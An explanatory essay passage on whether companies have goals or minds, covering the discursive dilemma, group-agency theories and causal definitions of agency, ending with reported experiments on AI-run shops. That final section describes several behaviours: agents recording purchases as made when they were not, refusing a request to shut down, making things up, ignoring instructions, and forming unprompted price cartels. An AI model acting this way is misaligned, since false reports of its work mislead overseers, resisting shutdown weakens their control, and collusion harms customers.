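The three directors have to decide whether to launch a ready-mixed concrete service. They agree that the launch is justified if and only if enough builders will order the concrete, the company can find a site for the mixing plant and the bank will lend the money. Each director doubts a different one of these conditions.

| | Enough builders will order | There is a site | The bank will lend | Launch |
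|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales director | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Yard director | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Finance director | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Vote | Yes, 2–1 | Yes, 2–1 | Yes, 2–1 | No, 0–3 |

A board's votes can be inconsistent even when each director's views are consistent. For example, the board may affirm everything needed to justify a launch and then deny that the launch is justified. Pettit calls this the discursive dilemma.

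The board could vote only on the launch, which philosophers call the conclusion-based procedure. The company would then not launch, but it would have no view about which of the three conditions had failed, so it could not explain the decision to the bank or its own sales staff. Under the premise-based procedure, the directors vote on the three conditions and the company accepts whatever follows. It launches the service and can fully explain why, although no director thinks the launch is justified.

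This can happen only if the directors disagree about at least three conditions. With only two, fewer than half of the directors could reject each one, so at least one director would accept both and favour the launch. Voting on premises could then overrule most of the directors, but not all of them.

The milder conflict may be common. Suppose each director independently accepts each condition with a probability of 80%. All three conditions then pass 72% of the time, while at least two directors favour the launch only 52% of the time. Two directors who accept all three conditions are enough to pass them, so the difference, 20%, is how often a vote on the conditions approves a launch that most directors oppose. The conditions pass despite unanimous opposition to the launch, as in the table, only 1.3% of the time, and on this model never more than 2%, whatever the probability of acceptance. Real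 directors share information and talk beforehand, so these conflicts would probably be less common.

List and Pettit proved in 2002 that no voting procedure can meet three requirements and always produce complete and consistent group judgements. The procedure must accept any consistent set of views from each member, give every member equal weight, and settle each question by the same rule, using only the members' views on that question. Letting one member decide everything would produce consistent judgements, but it wouldn't give everyone equal weight. The premise-based procedure violates the last requirement, because it settles the launch from the votes on other questions.

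A second board might have three directors who all doubt that the bank will lend but accept everything else. Its vote on the launch is also 0–3, but if it votes on the conditions, its company won't launch. So nobody can work out a company's judgement about a launch just from its directors' judgements about that launch. List and Pettit conclude that a group's attitudes are not a simple function of its members' attitudes, and credit such a group with a "surprising degree of autonomy". They still think that the company's judgement comes from its directors, and someone who knew the directors' views on every question, and the procedure, could work it out exactly.

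A conclusion that no member holds is not enough to show that a group has a mind. If the three directors guess that the valley will need 10,000, 12,000 and 20,000 bags, their average guess is 14,000. None of them believes that figure, and nobody thinks that an average has beliefs. The case for crediting the company with beliefs is that, unlike an average, it keeps its conclusion consistent with its other judgements, acts on it and later gives it as a reason.

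### Treating the company like a chess opponent

List and Pettit rely partly on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's account of what it is to have a mind. Dennett distinguished three ways of predicting what a thing will do. The first, the physical stance, is to predict from its material parts and the laws of nature. The second, the design stance, is to expect it to do what its maker designed it to do. For example, we expect pressing the L key on a computer to put an L on the screen. If water spilled on the keyboard prevents this, we can predict the failure only from the physical stance.

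Someone who takes the intentional stance toward a thing assumes that it is rational, works out what it ought to believe in its situation and what it presumably wants, and predicts that it will do whatever serves those wants. This is how to play against a chess computer. Nobody could work out its next move from its circuits in time, but a decent player who assumes that it knows the rules and wants to win can often predict the move.

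On the interpretivist view, which Dennett inspired, something is an agent if people can reliably explain and predict what it does by attributing beliefs and intentions to it, and no further internal feature is required. Deborah Tollefsen applies this to organisations, which she says "really have beliefs". In her view, someone who looks only at what each individual thinks will miss real patterns in social life. Members contribute to these patterns, she says, when they deliberate at work from the organisation's point of view and ask what it should conclude from the views it already holds. List is more cautious. In a 2021 paper, he treats successful prediction as a good sign that a group is an agent, but not as all that makes it one.

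Interpretivism makes it easier for a company to count as an agent, but not everything that looks purposeful counts. A rival who assumed that the company with the quarter-adding clerks wanted profit would predict its prices well only until a discount warehouse opened next door. An interpretivist can say that the rival had found a pattern too narrow to count as an aim. But interpretivism has no exact standard for how many changes in circumstances a prediction must survive.

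It also fits poorly with List and Pettit's claim that group agents are real. Roth (2014), in *Indispensability, the discursive dilemma, and groups with minds of their own*, points out that Dennett's view can be read as treating beliefs and desires as instruments for prediction, which would have no implications for what exists. On that reading, a company has beliefs in the same sense as a chess computer, and a sceptic about group agents could accept that.

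### What a corporate mind needs

Morrison and Mota instead ask what companies are useful for. They hold that the purpose of any organisation is to sustain a corporate mind, such as one that can pursue an airport project through forty years of construction. An organisation needs five things to do this fully. Certain people must have authority to act for it, and outsiders must know who they are. It must be able to own property, make contracts, and deliberate to remove inconsistencies from its intentions. It must also be able to say what it believes and intends, which they call conversability.

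The cement company needs all five to build its mixing plant. The bank wants to know who can sign for the loan, and whether the company will own the land and be bound by the contract in ten years. If the sales director promises the bank that the company will build and the finance director tells the cement works that it won't, neither statement is reliable. Morrison and Mota define corporate governance as whatever keeps an organisation's intentions, its statements about them and its authorised actions consistent. On this account, audits and board minutes protect shareholders and are also part of a company's mind working properly.

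Their theory deliberately takes no position on what companies ought to pursue. It gives a hospital, a church and a cement company the same purpose, sustaining a corporate mind, so it can't be used to determine whether the cement company intends to make money. To find that out, one has to look at the company's own plans and policies. They also hold that corporate minds derive from human ones, which makes corporate minds less independent than List and Pettit's talk of autonomy might suggest.

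### Who controls the vote

Pettit argued in 2014 that group agents are not fictions, answering three versions of the view that they are. The first is Anthony Quinton's view that ascribing a belief to a group is an indirect way of ascribing it to its members. The second is Thomas Hobbes's view that a group speaks only through a representative, such as a ruler or an assembly whose majority counts as the voice of all. The third comes from theorists of international relations, who often model a country as an agent, for example one that wants to cut its defence spending, without supposing that the agent exists.

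Pettit accepts that some talk of group beliefs is metaphor, as when people say what the bond market thinks. But the discursive dilemma shows that the majority in Hobbes's assembly may have no consistent view for the assembly to express, and that Quinton's method can attribute contradictory beliefs to a company. Pettit replies to theorists who call group agency a fiction that it is real if treating the group as an agent reliably explains what it does.

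Moen (2023), in *Groups as fictional agents*, accepts the dilemma but denies that the group controls the result. He applies the principle of parsimony that we should credit a thing with no more mind than we need to understand its behaviour. List and Pettit also accept this principle, so they have no reason to add a group mind if the members' own aims explain what the group does.

He looks first at who sets the agenda. Suppose the company secretary, who isn't a director, wants the concrete service. He puts the three conditions to a vote, and the company launches the service. If he had opposed it, he could have put only the launch to a vote, and it would have failed 0–3. The secretary's preference decided the outcome, even though the company seemed to have reasoned its way to it.

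Moen also argues that members can vote strategically. In the table, the sales director believes that enough builders will order the concrete. If she votes against that condition anyway, it fails 1–2 and so does the launch. The other two could do the same. She doesn't need to know how her colleagues will vote, because a "no" on any condition can only make the launch less likely. So a director who cared only about stopping the launch would vote against everything. If the launch goes ahead, Moen infers that the directors cared more about having the company adopt their views on the conditions than about the outcome, so their individual preferences explain the result without a group mind.

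This objection is serious because it covers exactly the case that List and Pettit rely on. A general theorem also supports it. When a decision has three or more possible outcomes, any procedure that isn't a dictatorship will sometimes reward a person for misreporting what she thinks or for choosing what goes on the agenda.

List and Pettit anticipate strategic voting and look for arrangements under which nobody gains by it. Voting on the conditions works if the directors care mainly about the conditions, and voting on the launch works if they care mainly about the launch. When neither is true, a group can try to change what its members care about, for instance by building a culture in which people respect colleagues who say what they honestly think. Moen (2019), in *Redundant Group Agency*, replies that this makes group agency an ideal that real groups may seldom reach. List and Pettit admit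 that it is hard to see how to change people in this way, though they think esteem could help.

Firms have some safeguards against manipulation that Moen's argument leaves out. A yard director who tells the board there is no site when she has a signed offer for one risks her job, and the minutes will record what she said. A firm can also have different people settle the three conditions in different months, before anyone knows that a launch depends on them. Neither safeguard rules out manipulation, but each makes honest reporting more likely without relying on unusual virtue.

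The dispute also depends on what one wants explained. Moen can use the directors' preferences to explain why this launch passed this afternoon. Those preferences are little help if the bank wants to know what the company will do next year, when two directors have retired. The company's procedure and its recorded judgements are a better guide, since the new directors will inherit both. Pettit and Frank Jackson argued in 1992 that explanations at different levels can complement each other in this way. Moen accepts that in general, but he thinks that strategic members too often make the group-level explanation unreliable. He also rejects List and Pettit's comparison of members to the neurons in a brain, because neurons don't act strategically. That difference is real, but it shows only that people can disrupt a group's reasoning, which is compatible with the group reasoning when they don't.

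### When a group denies what everyone in it believes

Moen's 2019 paper uses strategic voting to argue that groups make bad subjects for the intentional stance. In his example, every member of a political party believes that greenhouse-gas emissions cause global warming. Two thirds of them don't want the party to support policies that cut emissions, and they fear that it will have to if it accepts the science, so they vote against accepting it. The party then denies something that all its members believe. An observer who treated the party as a rational agent responding to evidence could not explain why it formed this belief, but the members' aims explain it easily.

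Individuals also deny awkward facts. Moen considers a woman, Linda, who rejects the evidence on warming because she wants to keep consuming as she does. He replies that the party, unlike Linda, contains smaller agents who cast votes. That is true, but an outside observer could understand both in the same way, as refusing to accept something because accepting it would have unwelcome consequences. The same assumption would make it easy to predict the behaviour of a tobacco company that denied its own scientists' findings, even though the company would be a worse truth-seeker than List and Pettit want an agent to be.

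Moen also describes a group that accepts a conclusion every member rejects, because two expert subgroups each settle a different condition. He treats the unanimous rejection as a reason to think that the group has gone wrong. But a company's conclusion can be better supported than the opinion of anyone on its board, as the concrete launch shows. Suppose each director is right about each condition 80% of the time, and that before the vote each condition was as likely to be true as false. A 2–1 vote for a condition makes it 80% likely to be true, so all three are true with a probability of 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or 51%, up from 12.5% before the vote. The launch is therefore slightly more likely than not to be justified, although all three directors privately reject it, and a director who learned how the others had voted should come to the same estimate.

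### Whether a company can want anything

*Desire, disagreement, and corporate mental states* (2023) uses the nature of desire to argue against group minds. On one common view, no basic mental state both represents the world, as a belief does, and motivates someone to change it, as a desire does. On a rival view, cognitivism, some states do both, so wanting a cigarette might include seeing a reason to smoke one.

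The paper first argues against cognitivism, the view that desires represent reasons. A smoker can crave a cigarette while believing she has no reason to smoke. If her craving also represented a reason, she would have two conflicting representations of the same fact, and the paper argues that it is more plausible that the craving represents nothing. Desires also tend to survive contrary evidence, and people don't offer "I want it" as proof that something is good. The paper then argues, using fire brigades as its example, that the best account of groups with minds would need states that both represent and motivate. If people have good reason to think there are no such states, they have good reason to think companies don't have minds.

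The cement company might have something like a mixed state. Suppose its manual says, "Builders who owe more than £5,000 are bad risks and must pay cash." The sentence both describes some builders and directs the clerks. But a defender of group minds can separate it into a belief about those builders and an aim of avoiding bad debts, since new figures could change the belief without changing the aim. The monthly accounts and the profit target are already separate. So the argument against group minds succeeds only if groups need states that can't be split this way, and a company that keeps its records apart from its targets seems a poor example of a group that needs them.

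Much of the evidence against cognitivism is also about how human desires feel. The paper accepts that few people think companies feel anything, and suggests that their desires would be of the calm kind that work unnoticed in the background. A defender who identifies a desire by what it does could go further, and say that how thirst feels does not determine how a company's targets must work.

### Whether indispensable means real

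All of these arguments depend on whether anyone needs to credit groups with minds, and Roth asks what "need" means here. It might mean that the best theory of some social fact refers to group minds, and that we should therefore believe in them, much as physicists believe in electrons. Roth considers this the weaker version, because social scientists have serious theories that refer only to individuals. Many people also find group minds so implausible that they would doubt the theory before they believed in them.

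Alternatively, the members of a group might be unable to achieve what they want unless the group is consistent. Suppose the cement company has £150,000 in the bank. In January its directors vote 2–1 to keep at least £100,000 in reserve. In February they vote 2–1 to spend £80,000 on a lorry, and in March 2–1 never to borrow. Each director could consistently have supported two of these plans and opposed the third, but the company can't carry out all three, so the directors have to give one up. Roth reads Pettit as relying on this practical need, which arises for the people making the decision and not for an observer explaining it.

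The practical need supports the claim that groups must reason consistently, but Roth thinks it takes a further step to show that a group has a mind. If what the members do fully explains the group's consistency, counting the group as another mind may count the same thinking twice. We don't credit a puppet with a mind when a puppeteer is controlling it. The practical version also raises the question of why it is rational for members to go along with the group. The director who most wanted the lorry needs a reason to accept losing it, and the clerk who cancels the order needs a reason to cancel it.

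Pettit's partial answer, in a 2023 paper, is that members must knowingly play their parts but need not share the group's goal, or even join willingly. A clerk can cancel the lorry for the sake of her wages, as long as she foresees that she is helping the company carry out its decision. Her aim is to be paid and the company's is to keep its reserve, so one isn't a summary of the other. This does more to separate the two aims than to answer the charge of double counting, since a sceptic can still say that the clerks, the directors and their rules are all there is to the company's aim. Pettit and List agree that there is nothing else to the company, but they think that those people and rules, organised in the right way, amount to an agent.

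### What a company's past adds

Pettit contrasts human groups with ant colonies, which also pursue goals in varied conditions. Ants play their parts more or less mechanically, but he assumes that people can't become a group agent through something that operates "behind our backs". Market selection acts on companies and leaves their staff aware of what they are doing, so it isn't a process of this kind. It can preserve a company whose staff go along with good procedures, but it depends on the staff to do so.

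Pettit remarks in passing that an agent usually achieves its goals because something has selected or designed it to do so. He doesn't ask which, and none of French, List, Tollefsen, or Morrison and Mota makes a firm's competitive history a condition of its having a mind. Two cement companies could have the same rules, records and monthly meeting, even though one has outlasted thirty rivals and the other opened last Monday. If functions come from past success, the new company's pricing rule may not have one yet. But on these accounts, if the old company believes that cement costs £8.40 and intends to make £60,000 this year, so does the new one.

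These theories give no special place to profit either. If the meeting had instead approved a budget with a target for the number of builders supplied, or for years without a redundancy, the company would have that goal by the same reasoning. Which of these companies would still be open in thirty years depends on the market, and philosophers of group agency have left that question to others.

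## Can a firm's behaviour show whether it has a goal?

Outsiders seldom see a company's targets and minutes, so they usually have to judge from its conduct whether it has a goal. They can't tell the rule-following clerks from an owner who wants profit by looking at a record of profitable prices. But the clerks and the owner would charge different prices if the market changed, and some computer scientists define an agent by this kind of difference.

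### Changing what a price does

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines agents, roughly, as systems that would adapt their policy if their actions affected the world differently. A policy is a rule for choosing an action given what one knows. A firm that sets its price to maximise profit would probably set a different price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe would not change if the pipe were wider, so it isn't an agent.

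Laurent Orseau and others suggested that something is an agent if assuming it has an objective gives a shorter description of its behaviour. Kenton and colleagues object that this method uses only what the thing actually did, so it may count a rock as an agent. Friedman's as-if explanation has the same weakness when it rests only on how firms have behaved so far.

The paper's worked example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. The cheese is on the right nine times out of ten and on the left otherwise. The floor is icy, so a quarter of the time the mouse slips and ends up on the opposite side from the one it chose. If it chooses the right-hand square, it finds the cheese 70% of the time. If the experimenters start putting the cheese on the left nine times out of ten, a mouse that wants cheese will learn to choose the left. It will also learn to choose the left if the cheese is still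 usually on the right but the ice starts to send the mouse the wrong way three times out of four.

A change tests for a goal only if it lasts and the mouse can find out about it. Moving the cheese once, after the mouse has chosen, doesn't show what the mouse wants. Similarly, a good test of a company is a discount warehouse that opens next door and stays there, not one bad week of sales. The clerks would keep adding a quarter to the cost, while an owner who wanted profit would probably cut the price. The clerks do change their price when the cost of cement changes, but only because they are following the same policy of adding a quarter.

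### Telling a goal from a means

A company that adapts might be pursuing sales, growth or profit, and its history is often not enough to tell which. Kenton and colleagues separate goals from means by cutting the link between them. Suppose the cement company's bank guarantees it a profit of £50,000 whatever it sells, and then builders become more sensitive to price. If the company still adjusts its price to keep its sales up, it wants sales for their own sake. If it stops adjusting, sales were only a means to profit.

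Tests for goals also check whether a thing responds because of what its action will bring about. Suppose a price board is wired to an index of building activity, so its prices rise in a boom. If the government fixed what builders actually paid, the board's prices would no longer affect anything, but they would still change with the index. In the same situation, a company that wanted profit would have no reason to keep changing its posted prices.

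Kenton and colleagues prove that their procedure correctly identifies decisions and goals, given certain assumptions. One is that every agent always does the best it can for itself, which few companies manage. A company may have profit as its goal and still miss a chance to make more, or keep an old price for two years because its managers can't agree on a new one. So adapting in the right way is better evidence that a company has a goal than failing to adapt is evidence that it has none.

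The result also depends on what the investigator measures. An economist who recorded prices and sales but not profits would conclude that sales were the company's goal, because the procedure gives that label to whatever leads directly to the unrecorded profits. Nor can an economist rearrange a town's cement trade fifty times to see what one merchant does. Commenting on zac_kenton's forum post about the work, Tom Everitt, a co-author of the paper, wrote that its main value is conceptual clarification and that whether practical algorithms exist is almost irrelevant.

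Adaptation is also a matter of degree. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, in *Agency from a causal perspective*, suggest measuring how quickly and how well a system adapts, which changes in its surroundings it can cope with, and how easily it can take on a different goal. A company that reprices within a week of the warehouse opening adapts faster than one that waits for its annual review.

### When the maker adapts and the thing does not

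A thermostat turns on the heater when a room is cold. If somebody replaced the heater with a machine that cooled the room, the thermostat would still turn it on, so Kenton and colleagues say it isn't an agent. But if its designers had known about the new machine, they would have built a different thermostat, so the thermostat together with the process that created it counts as an agent. Similarly, a computer program that learns by trial and error usually isn't an agent on their definition if it stops learning once its training ends, but the training process is.

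The clerks' rule also came from a process that would have produced a different rule if adding a quarter had lost money. MacDermott and colleagues accept this kind of adaptation, comparing a person who puts on a coat with a species that grows warmer fur over many generations. On this view the trade adapts, and each yard inherits a rule that suited past conditions.

But market selection is much worse at adapting firms than designers are at adapting a thermostat. When returns were reversed for the three merchants, their trade took decades to recover, and Blume and Easley showed that selection can even favour wasteful firms. So the trade adapts to some changes, slowly and not always for the better, while the clerks in each yard don't adapt at all.

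### Treating a group as one chooser

The price a company charges may depend on a dozen people, each adapting for their own reasons. In *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026) propose a way to tell when such a group amounts to a single agent. They are concerned with AI safety, because several simple AI systems might inadvertently form a collective agent with goals that none of them has, but their definition applies equally to people.

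The cement company can be modelled in two ways. The detailed model includes every director, with her own aims, and the rules by which they settle a price. The simple model has a single chooser called "the company". A translation key specifies which facts about the directors correspond to which facts about the company. To test the simple model, we change something in the detailed one, such as the tax on diesel or a director's opinion of the warehouse, and work out the new price. We then translate the change into the simple model and work out the price there. The simple model is a valid abstraction if the two prices agree for every change the key covers, and also when nothing changes. If its single chooser also responds rationally to some goal in every situation, the group is a collective agent with that goal.

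This resembles interpretivism but is stricter, because the prediction has to hold under every change the key covers. An investigator still decides what the key covers, however. If it included costs but left out competitors, the quarter-adding clerks would look more flexible than they are, because nobody would check what they did when the warehouse opened.

People who share a goal don't necessarily form a collective agent. Suppose the sales manager and the yard foreman both care only about the company's profit. The company makes £100,000 if both stick with bags, £200,000 if both switch to bulk deliveries, and nothing if only one of them switches. If both are using bags, neither can raise profit by switching alone, so they may keep using bags for years. A single chooser would always pick bulk, so a model with one chooser gives the wrong prediction. Jørgensen and colleagues show that if each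 person acts on the assumption that the other will follow, both switch, and the model with one chooser is correct.

### Agents that want nothing

If any goal is allowed, anything fits the definition of an agent. For someone who is equally satisfied whatever happens, every action is a best action. A rock can therefore be described as perfectly maximising a quantity that never changes. Jørgensen and colleagues point out that this description makes no false predictions, but only because it makes no useful ones.

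They therefore define a non-trivial agent as one whose policy differs between at least two situations. The rock does not meet this definition, and neither do the clerks, because they add a quarter whatever the market is like.

This requirement is easy to meet. Suppose a merchant always copies its rival's percentage markup on costs. Its policy changes whenever the rival's does, and every policy is optimal for an agent that maximises a constant, so the merchant formally counts as a non-trivial agent with that goal. The label is informative only if we name a goal and check whether the merchant responds rationally to it. This merchant doesn't respond rationally to profit, because it would copy even a markup that lost it money.

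### A forecaster and a sales manager

The clearest example of a group with a goal that none of its members has comes from machine learning. Actor-critic methods, a family of techniques for training AI systems, divide the work between two parts. The critic predicts how much reward each action will bring, and its score depends on how accurate the prediction is. The actor chooses an action, and its score is the reward the critic predicted for that action. So neither part is scored on the reward the program actually receives.

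A company could be organised in the same way. Suppose a forecaster estimates the profit at each price and earns a bonus for accuracy, while the sales manager earns a bonus for choosing the price with the highest forecast. When cement costs £8.40 a bag, the forecaster predicts a profit of £10,000 at £10.00 and £55,800 at £10.50, so the manager picks £10.50. After the warehouse opens, the forecaster expects sales of 60,000 bags at £10.50, for a loss of £24,000, and 95,000 bags at £10.00, for a profit of £2,000, so the manager switches to £10.00. Neither is paid for profit, but the company still charges whichever price is most profitable.

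Kenton and colleagues had already analysed the program and found two agents with different goals. They noted that it could also be represented as one agent pursuing the reward. They showed that the choice matters because an investigator who treated only the critic as an agent would wrongly conclude that the program had no incentive to influence its surroundings. The critic's only goal is to forecast accurately, so it has no reason to prefer one outcome over another if it can forecast both equally well.

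Jørgensen and colleagues provide the missing justification for modelling the pair as one agent. They prove that, with two actions and two possible outcomes, the pair always chooses the same action as a single agent that wants the reward, whatever the probability of each outcome given each action and of a reward given each outcome. The simple model is therefore a valid abstraction, and its one agent has a goal that neither part has.

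The proof covers changes to the surroundings and to the action, but the simple model has no equivalent of the critic. If a rival bribed the forecaster to predict high profits at £12.00, the sales manager would charge £12.00 and the company would lose money. The forecaster and sales manager together pursue profit only as long as the forecaster forecasts honestly.

This is perhaps the best answer yet to the view that a company's goal must be the goal of somebody in it, since nobody in this company needs to want profit. A sceptic can reply that somebody designed the bonuses, probably to make a profit, but the pair would carry on without that designer, as Pettit's robot would without its own.

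### Five countries and a thousand citizens

Real groups rarely fit a simple model exactly, so Jørgensen and colleagues also measured how closely a simple model can fit a group. They simulated five countries with 1,000 citizens in total, the smallest with 99 and the largest with 412. Citizens vote on how much their country will pollute. Each citizen gains from some pollution at home, with diminishing returns, and is harmed by the world's total pollution. A change in taxes, for example, can reduce a citizen's taste for pollution by a given amount.

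The detailed model works out the result for all 1,000 citizens. The simple model treats each country as a single chooser with the same kind of preferences as a citizen. The researchers trained a neural network, a program that learns from examples, to work out how changes in the citizens' tastes should alter the countries' preferences. They trained it on 1,000 sets of changes and tested it on 500 others. They compared it with a baseline that always predicted the pollution levels from before any change.

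They tried three voting rules. Under the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) rule, citizens report their preferences, payments make it in their interest to do so honestly, and the country picks the level that maximises their total satisfaction. Median voting picks the median of the levels citizens want. Under the third rule, a randomly drawn citizen decides for the whole country.

| Voting rule | Error with countries as agents | Error of the baseline | Change in error |
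|---|---|---|---|
| VCG | 0.062 | 1.254 | 95.0% lower |
| Median | 0.142 | 1.248 | 88.6% lower |
| Random dictator | 5.077 | 4.645 | 9.3% higher |

The VCG result was guaranteed. Adding up the citizens' preferences gives the same kind of formula that the simple model assumes for a country, so each country behaves exactly like a single chooser, and the remaining error comes from training the network. Median voting has no such guarantee, so its 88.6% is more informative. Under the random dictator, each country follows one person's preferences at any given time, but a different person's after each draw. Nobody can predict from the citizens' tastes who will be drawn, and the network did slightly worse than assuming that nothing would change.

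The baseline is easy to beat because it doesn't use the taxes. The simple model is also very flexible. It predicts a country's pollution as α/2 − δQ, where α measures the country's taste for pollution, δ its dislike of the world's total pollution, and Q that total. The researchers estimate δ once and use the network to set α from the tastes of all 1,000 citizens, including those abroad. But for any five levels of pollution, the model predicts them exactly if each country's α is set to 2(q + δQ), where q is the country's own level. The network could therefore have predicted pollution well even if treating countries as choosers didn't help.

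So the low errors show that pollution is predictable from citizens' tastes under two of the rules, but they are weaker evidence that countries act as agents. A harder test would make a country's taste depend only on its own citizens, then check whether the country responds as predicted when its neighbours change. Jørgensen and colleagues call the simulation a proof of concept and say they preferred simplicity to realistic assumptions. For companies, the simulation suggests that assuming a single aim predicts a board's behaviour better when the board sets prices by the median of its directors' views than when it draws lots each January to choose who decides.

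### Why fixed routines don't add up to an agent

Jørgensen and colleagues also prove a result in the other direction, Proposition 16, which gives conditions under which a group can't be a non-trivial agent. The proposition requires that every part responsible for the group's decision follows a policy that never changes, whatever happens elsewhere. It also requires that the simple model is a valid abstraction, that every situation the model can describe corresponds to something that could happen to the parts, and that the translation preserves all the information on which the group bases its decision.

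To prove this, consider any two situations in the simple model and the corresponding situations for the parts. The parts follow the same policies in both, so they act the same way given the same information. The translation loses none of that information, so the group also acts the same way. Its policy is therefore the same in every situation, and it isn't a non-trivial agent.

The condition about information prevents an observer from mistaking a change in costs for a change in policy. Suppose an observer records only whether a delivery of cement was cheap, meaning under £9.00 a bag. In the first year, cheap cement costs £8.00 and the clerks charge £10.00. In the second, it costs £8.80 and they charge £11.00. The observer sees two different prices for cheap cement and may think that the company has changed its policy, although the clerks added a quarter to the cost in both years.

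Jørgensen and colleagues don't apply the proposition to firms, but it seems to fit a company that runs entirely on rigid routines. For example, the clerks might always add a quarter, the yard might always reorder when it is down to 500 bags, and the drivers might always get a bonus per delivery. If the conditions hold, the company isn't a non-trivial agent, no matter how many such routines it has or how well they work together. That would hold even if thirty years of competition had removed every yard whose routines fitted together badly, because the proposition concerns only whether the routines can change now. If that is right, market selection among firms with fixed routines can't turn any of them into an agent, on this definition, unless it also spreads routines that respond to their results.

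Nelson and Winter's firms, which search for a better technique when profit falls too low, have routines of that kind. The proposition doesn't apply to them, but that doesn't make them agents, because a search might respond to the market without serving any consistent goal. The routine for searching may itself be fixed, and then the verdict depends on what an investigator counts as the policy. The production technique changes, but the whole procedure, treated as one policy that takes past profits as information, never does. Kenton and colleagues accept this kind of dependence and warn that how finely an investigator divides things up may affect whether she finds an agent at all.

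The proposition also allows the whole trade to adapt while its merchants' credit terms stay the same, because the merchants' sizes still respond to the market.

### Whose goal the company pursues

A company whose owner raises the price to pay for her daughter's wedding would easily pass both tests. It adapts when the warehouse opens, and a model with one chooser predicts it well because the owner makes the choices, but the goal is hers. The simulated countries raise a similar problem, since under VCG a country's preferences are just the sum of its citizens' preferences. A company can therefore be a collective agent in this sense without having a goal of its own.

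A further experiment could help separate the two. Suppose the owner stops caring about money and nobody changes the company's procedures. If the company soon stops responding to the warehouse, it was pursuing her goal. If the forecaster and the sales manager carry on as before, the profit-seeking comes from how they work together.

Neither test requires anything in the company to represent profit. The forecaster's figures represent future profits, but a rule that cut the price by 10p whenever the yard was full might respond to many of the same changes without using any such figures. MacDermott and colleagues say a later result will show that a system must have a causal model to adapt. For a merchant, that model would represent how prices affect sales. The result would link behaviour to something inside the company, but the model would be closer to a belief about builders than to a target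 for profit. The result also would not settle whether the model belonged to the company or to its sales manager.

Corver (2025), in *Explaining collective agency*, argues that nobody can interpret a group accurately without looking inside it. He thinks the main evidence for what a company believes or intends should be the beliefs and intentions of the people involved in its internal processes. Jørgensen and colleagues deliberately treat the group as a black box. That is enough for a rival who only needs to predict next month's price. Someone who wants to know whether the company itself aims at profit also has to find out what the forecaster, the sales manager and the owner each think they are doing.

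Neither test depends on where a goal came from. Two companies with the same response to each change get the same result, whether a founder set the profit target or competition removed the rivals that had none.

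## What have experiments with AI-run companies shown?

Someone who builds a company out of AI agents can read the instructions she gave them and every message they sent. Outsiders can rarely see this much of an ordinary company. An AI agent here is a large language model, a program trained on text to produce text, that can also use tools such as email or a payment system. Engineers use the term whether or not the program meets philosophers' definition of an agent.

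In most of these experiments, someone told the agents what to aim for, so a company that pursued profit was pursuing a goal it had been given.

### A shop told to make a profit

In 2025 the AI developer Anthropic and the start-up Andon Labs opened a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. A single agent named Claudius, a version of Anthropic's Claude model, ran the shop. Its instructions, quoted in Willison's *Project Vend*, told it "to generate profits" and warned that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below $0.

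Claudius's written goal was to make a profit, but its habits mattered more, and it lost money. According to Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), it handed out discounts indiscriminately, and staff talked it into selling tungsten cubes at a substantial loss. Anthropic suspects that the model's training to be helpful led it to make business decisions like a friend who wants to be nice.

For the second phase, Anthropic used newer models and gave Claudius a manager, an agent called Seymour Cash. Cash set targets, such as selling 100 items in a week, and Claudius had to report on them, which looks much like the cement company's monthly meeting. Discounts fell by about 80% and giveaways by half. But Cash approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them, tripled the number of refunds and doubled store credits. The two agents sometimes exchanged messages all night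 about "eternal transcendence". Both ran on the same underlying model, so Cash had many of the same weaknesses as Claudius.

The shop did begin to make money, and losing weeks became rare. Anthropic thinks this may have happened in spite of the manager. It gives more credit to a procedure that made Claudius check prices and delivery times before answering a customer, which led to higher prices and longer waits. The evidence for any single cause is weak, because Anthropic changed many things at once and its staff were also tiring of haggling.

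More importantly, people at Anthropic and Andon Labs, not Claudius, noticed the losses and adopted the procedure, much as a thermostat's designers adapt it to a new heater. Outsiders could also confuse Claudius about who was in charge. One member of staff persuaded it that his colleagues had voted for a name for the new manager, and Claudius then announced that a man called Mihir was the real chief executive. The overseers had to step in.

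### Bigger shops and smaller jobs

Andon Labs later opened Andon Market, a shop in San Francisco run by an agent called Luna. KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* reports that the owners gave Luna $100,000, a three-year lease and the goal of turning a profit. Blooloop's *Andon Market* quotes the company's statement that Luna could "do whatever it wanted" with the premises, but this freedom covered only the means of pursuing that goal. Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026) describes Luna handling hiring, stock, prices and suppliers, and Bloomberg's *An AI Agent Takes Over a Store and Orders Too Many Candles* (2026) calls it in effect the chief executive. Luna made mistakes with staff schedules and placed large, unnecessary orders. It forecast a profit within three months, which the founders thought unlikely.

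Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine*, reports that in the later shops and cafés a lead agent acts as chief executive, and other agents under it handle purchasing, customer messages and logistics. Andon Labs employs the human staff at Andon Market. Andon Labs co-founder Lukas Petersson says he doesn't think humans could run the original vending machine much better, but he offers no financial accounts to support this, and he admits that the café and the shop are messier.

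Lichtenberg also reports that about 25 journalists tested another of the company's agents, Vendo, by asking it to buy supplies for a conference. Overloaded with requests, it recorded items as bought when they were not, then ordered everything the night before the conference. It also refused one journalist's request to shut itself down and hand control to a human. This refusal is weak evidence that it was protecting itself, because it turned down other requests from the same testers, including one backed by a forged letter.

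The auditing firm KPMG and the University of Amsterdam tried a "zero-person company". Five agents with executive roles had to decide what business to start. After consulting a human supervisory board, the agent acting as chief executive chose a webshop for personalised AI art. Agents with roles such as finance director soon drifted, made things up, ignored instructions or stopped working. The researchers then mapped the company's processes in detail and gave each small task to a short-lived agent. KPMG says this works much better, but it publishes no sales figures. In the new design no agent needs to know what the company is for, because the researchers' map sets out how the tasks fit together.

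Andon Labs also runs simulated businesses. Its Vending-Bench tests whether a single agent can manage one over a long period, and Vending-Bench Arena makes several agents compete. *Agent Bazaar* (Karten, Crow and Jin, 2026) reports that leading models in the Arena came to exploit monopolies and form de facto price cartels without anyone telling them to. *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* (2026) describes similar collusion among agents with competing profit goals, but cautions that such studies often use only two agents and fixed rules. A cartel of this kind is a new pattern of behaviour, but it doesn't require a new goal, since each seller earns more when prices stay high.

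### Teams that lose sight of a limit

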